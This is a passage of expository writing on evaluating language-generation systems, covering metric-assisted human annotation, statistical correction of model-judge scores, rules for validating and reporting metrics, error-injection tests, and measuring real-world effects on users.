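To decide which of two systems is better, an evaluator needs the metric to predict the difference between their ratings on the same input. This is harder than predicting the ratings themselves. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, examined six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Averaged over all metrics, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.43 for individual ratings, but only between 0.17 and 0.25 for differences. If L inputs have human ratings and U others have only metric scores:

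share of ratings saved = r² × U / (L + U)

With 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones, a metric whose correlation with human ratings is 0.25 saves 5% of the ratings, and one whose correlation is 0.6 saves 29%. If people have rated every input, the metric saves no ratings. Savings were larger with MetricX, a learned metric, than with BLEU.

Relying on a judge alone was much worse. Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems using only scores from GEMBA, a model judge for translation. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference in human ratings on the full dataset. Combining GEMBA with human ratings raised that share to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human ratings alone.

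Raters should see both systems' outputs for the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The sample also shouldn't be too small. In simulations with 20 rated inputs, the usual test found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed near 5%.

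If the ratings are yes or no, the correction is easy to do by hand. The formula in a 2026 version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* starts with the share of outputs that the judge accepts and subtracts the judge's average error on a sample that people have checked. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, it accepts 82% and people accept 70%, so its average error is 12 points and the corrected figure is 68%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this approach to document rankings.

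With a poor judge, subtracting the whole error can add more noise than it removes. Chaganty and colleagues' method avoids this because α is close to zero when the metric and the ratings are barely related. But none of these methods guarantees a better choice of system. Liu and colleagues found that more accurate averages for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

### Rules for using a score

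**Evaluators should validate the metric on the same task, with systems of similar strength.** ROUGE scores matched human judgements of which summaries covered a reference, but not of which ones readers preferred, and including a few very weak systems can make almost any metric look good. Validation also needs enough ratings. With 100 rated outputs, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. The ratings need checking too, because crowd workers may have a chatbot do the rating, as Reiter warns.

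**An evaluation should never judge a system with a metric used to build it.** Optimising a system for a metric makes its score on that metric misleading, and the optimisation can be indirect. Gehrmann notes that developers often use metrics to produce training data for reward models, so a system may have learned to produce outputs that a metric scores highly even if its developers never used that metric as a reward.

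**An evaluation should report the software and settings behind its scores.** For BLEU and ROUGE, these are the program, its version, how it splits text into words, and the number of references. For a model judge, they are the exact model, the prompt, the order of the answers, and the number of runs. Without these details, readers can't tell an improvement from a change in settings. Publishing the outputs helps even more, because later researchers can rescore them with better metrics instead of keeping an old one for comparison.

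In a checklist, Yang and colleagues recommend stating what each score stands for and using metrics suited to particular qualities, such as MiniCheck for the factual accuracy of summaries. For translation, they advise relying mainly on COMET or MetricX and keeping BLEU for comparison with older work. WMT's recent results are a reason to give overlap metrics more weight than they suggest, especially if developers may have tuned a system to a learned metric.

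**Evaluators should read a sample of the outputs.** Anyone who had read a few summaries from the models trained on ROUGE would have noticed the broken sentences. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one example.

It also helps to read outputs on which the metric and the raters disagree. Chaganty and colleagues had people check 1,455 different answers to questions. Of the answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, 94% were correct, but so were 71% of those below it, so a low score was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Some scoring errors came from the references. For a question about when a fetus's movements can first be felt, the reference was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, but two systems that gave the same answer got perfect scores.

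**An evaluation should also report tests built around known errors.** An evaluator can take a correct output, make one change that matters, and check whether the metric scores the original higher. In text, the change might remove "not" or alter a dose. In an image, it might change the number of objects or add one that the prompt rules out. These tests show whether a metric detects a particular error, which its average correlation with human judgement may hide.

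Language models can produce such errors in bulk. Eigler and colleagues tested metrics this way and found that chrF tracked the level of damage much more reliably than BLEU. Someone still has to define which errors matter for the task. The model that writes the errors also shouldn't be the judge under test, since it would have the same blind spots in both roles. A metric that passes may still miss errors that nobody thought to include.

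### Measuring what happens to users

An average score is a poor guide to rare, serious failures. Reiter gives the example of a medical system that would be unacceptable because 0.1% of its outputs are harmful, even though the other 99.9% are good. On a scale of 0 to 100, those harmful outputs can't lower the average by more than 0.1 points. To be 95% confident that the rate of harmful outputs is below 0.1%, an evaluator would have to check about 3,000 random outputs and find no harmful ones. Random samples also provide little evidence about how a system responds to deliberate attacks, so evaluators have to test for those failures separately and keep monitoring the system after release.

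Reiter also argues that researchers should measure a system's effect in real use much more often. In the medical study described earlier, language models also did well when another language model played the patient, and only the test with real people revealed the problem.

For the patient leaflet, the outcome that matters is whether patients take the medicine correctly. In a randomised trial, researchers would give some patients the machine translation and others a professional one, and compare how many made mistakes. A company could run a similar comparison, an A/B test, on its users. Comparing results before and after introducing a system is easier, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. Interviews can help explain why patients misunderstood a sentence, which a count of mistakes can't.

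Such studies are expensive. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dosing mistakes from 10% to 8%. Reiter expects most evaluations to keep using simpler and cheaper methods even in 2036, but hopes that a significant number will measure real-world impact by then.
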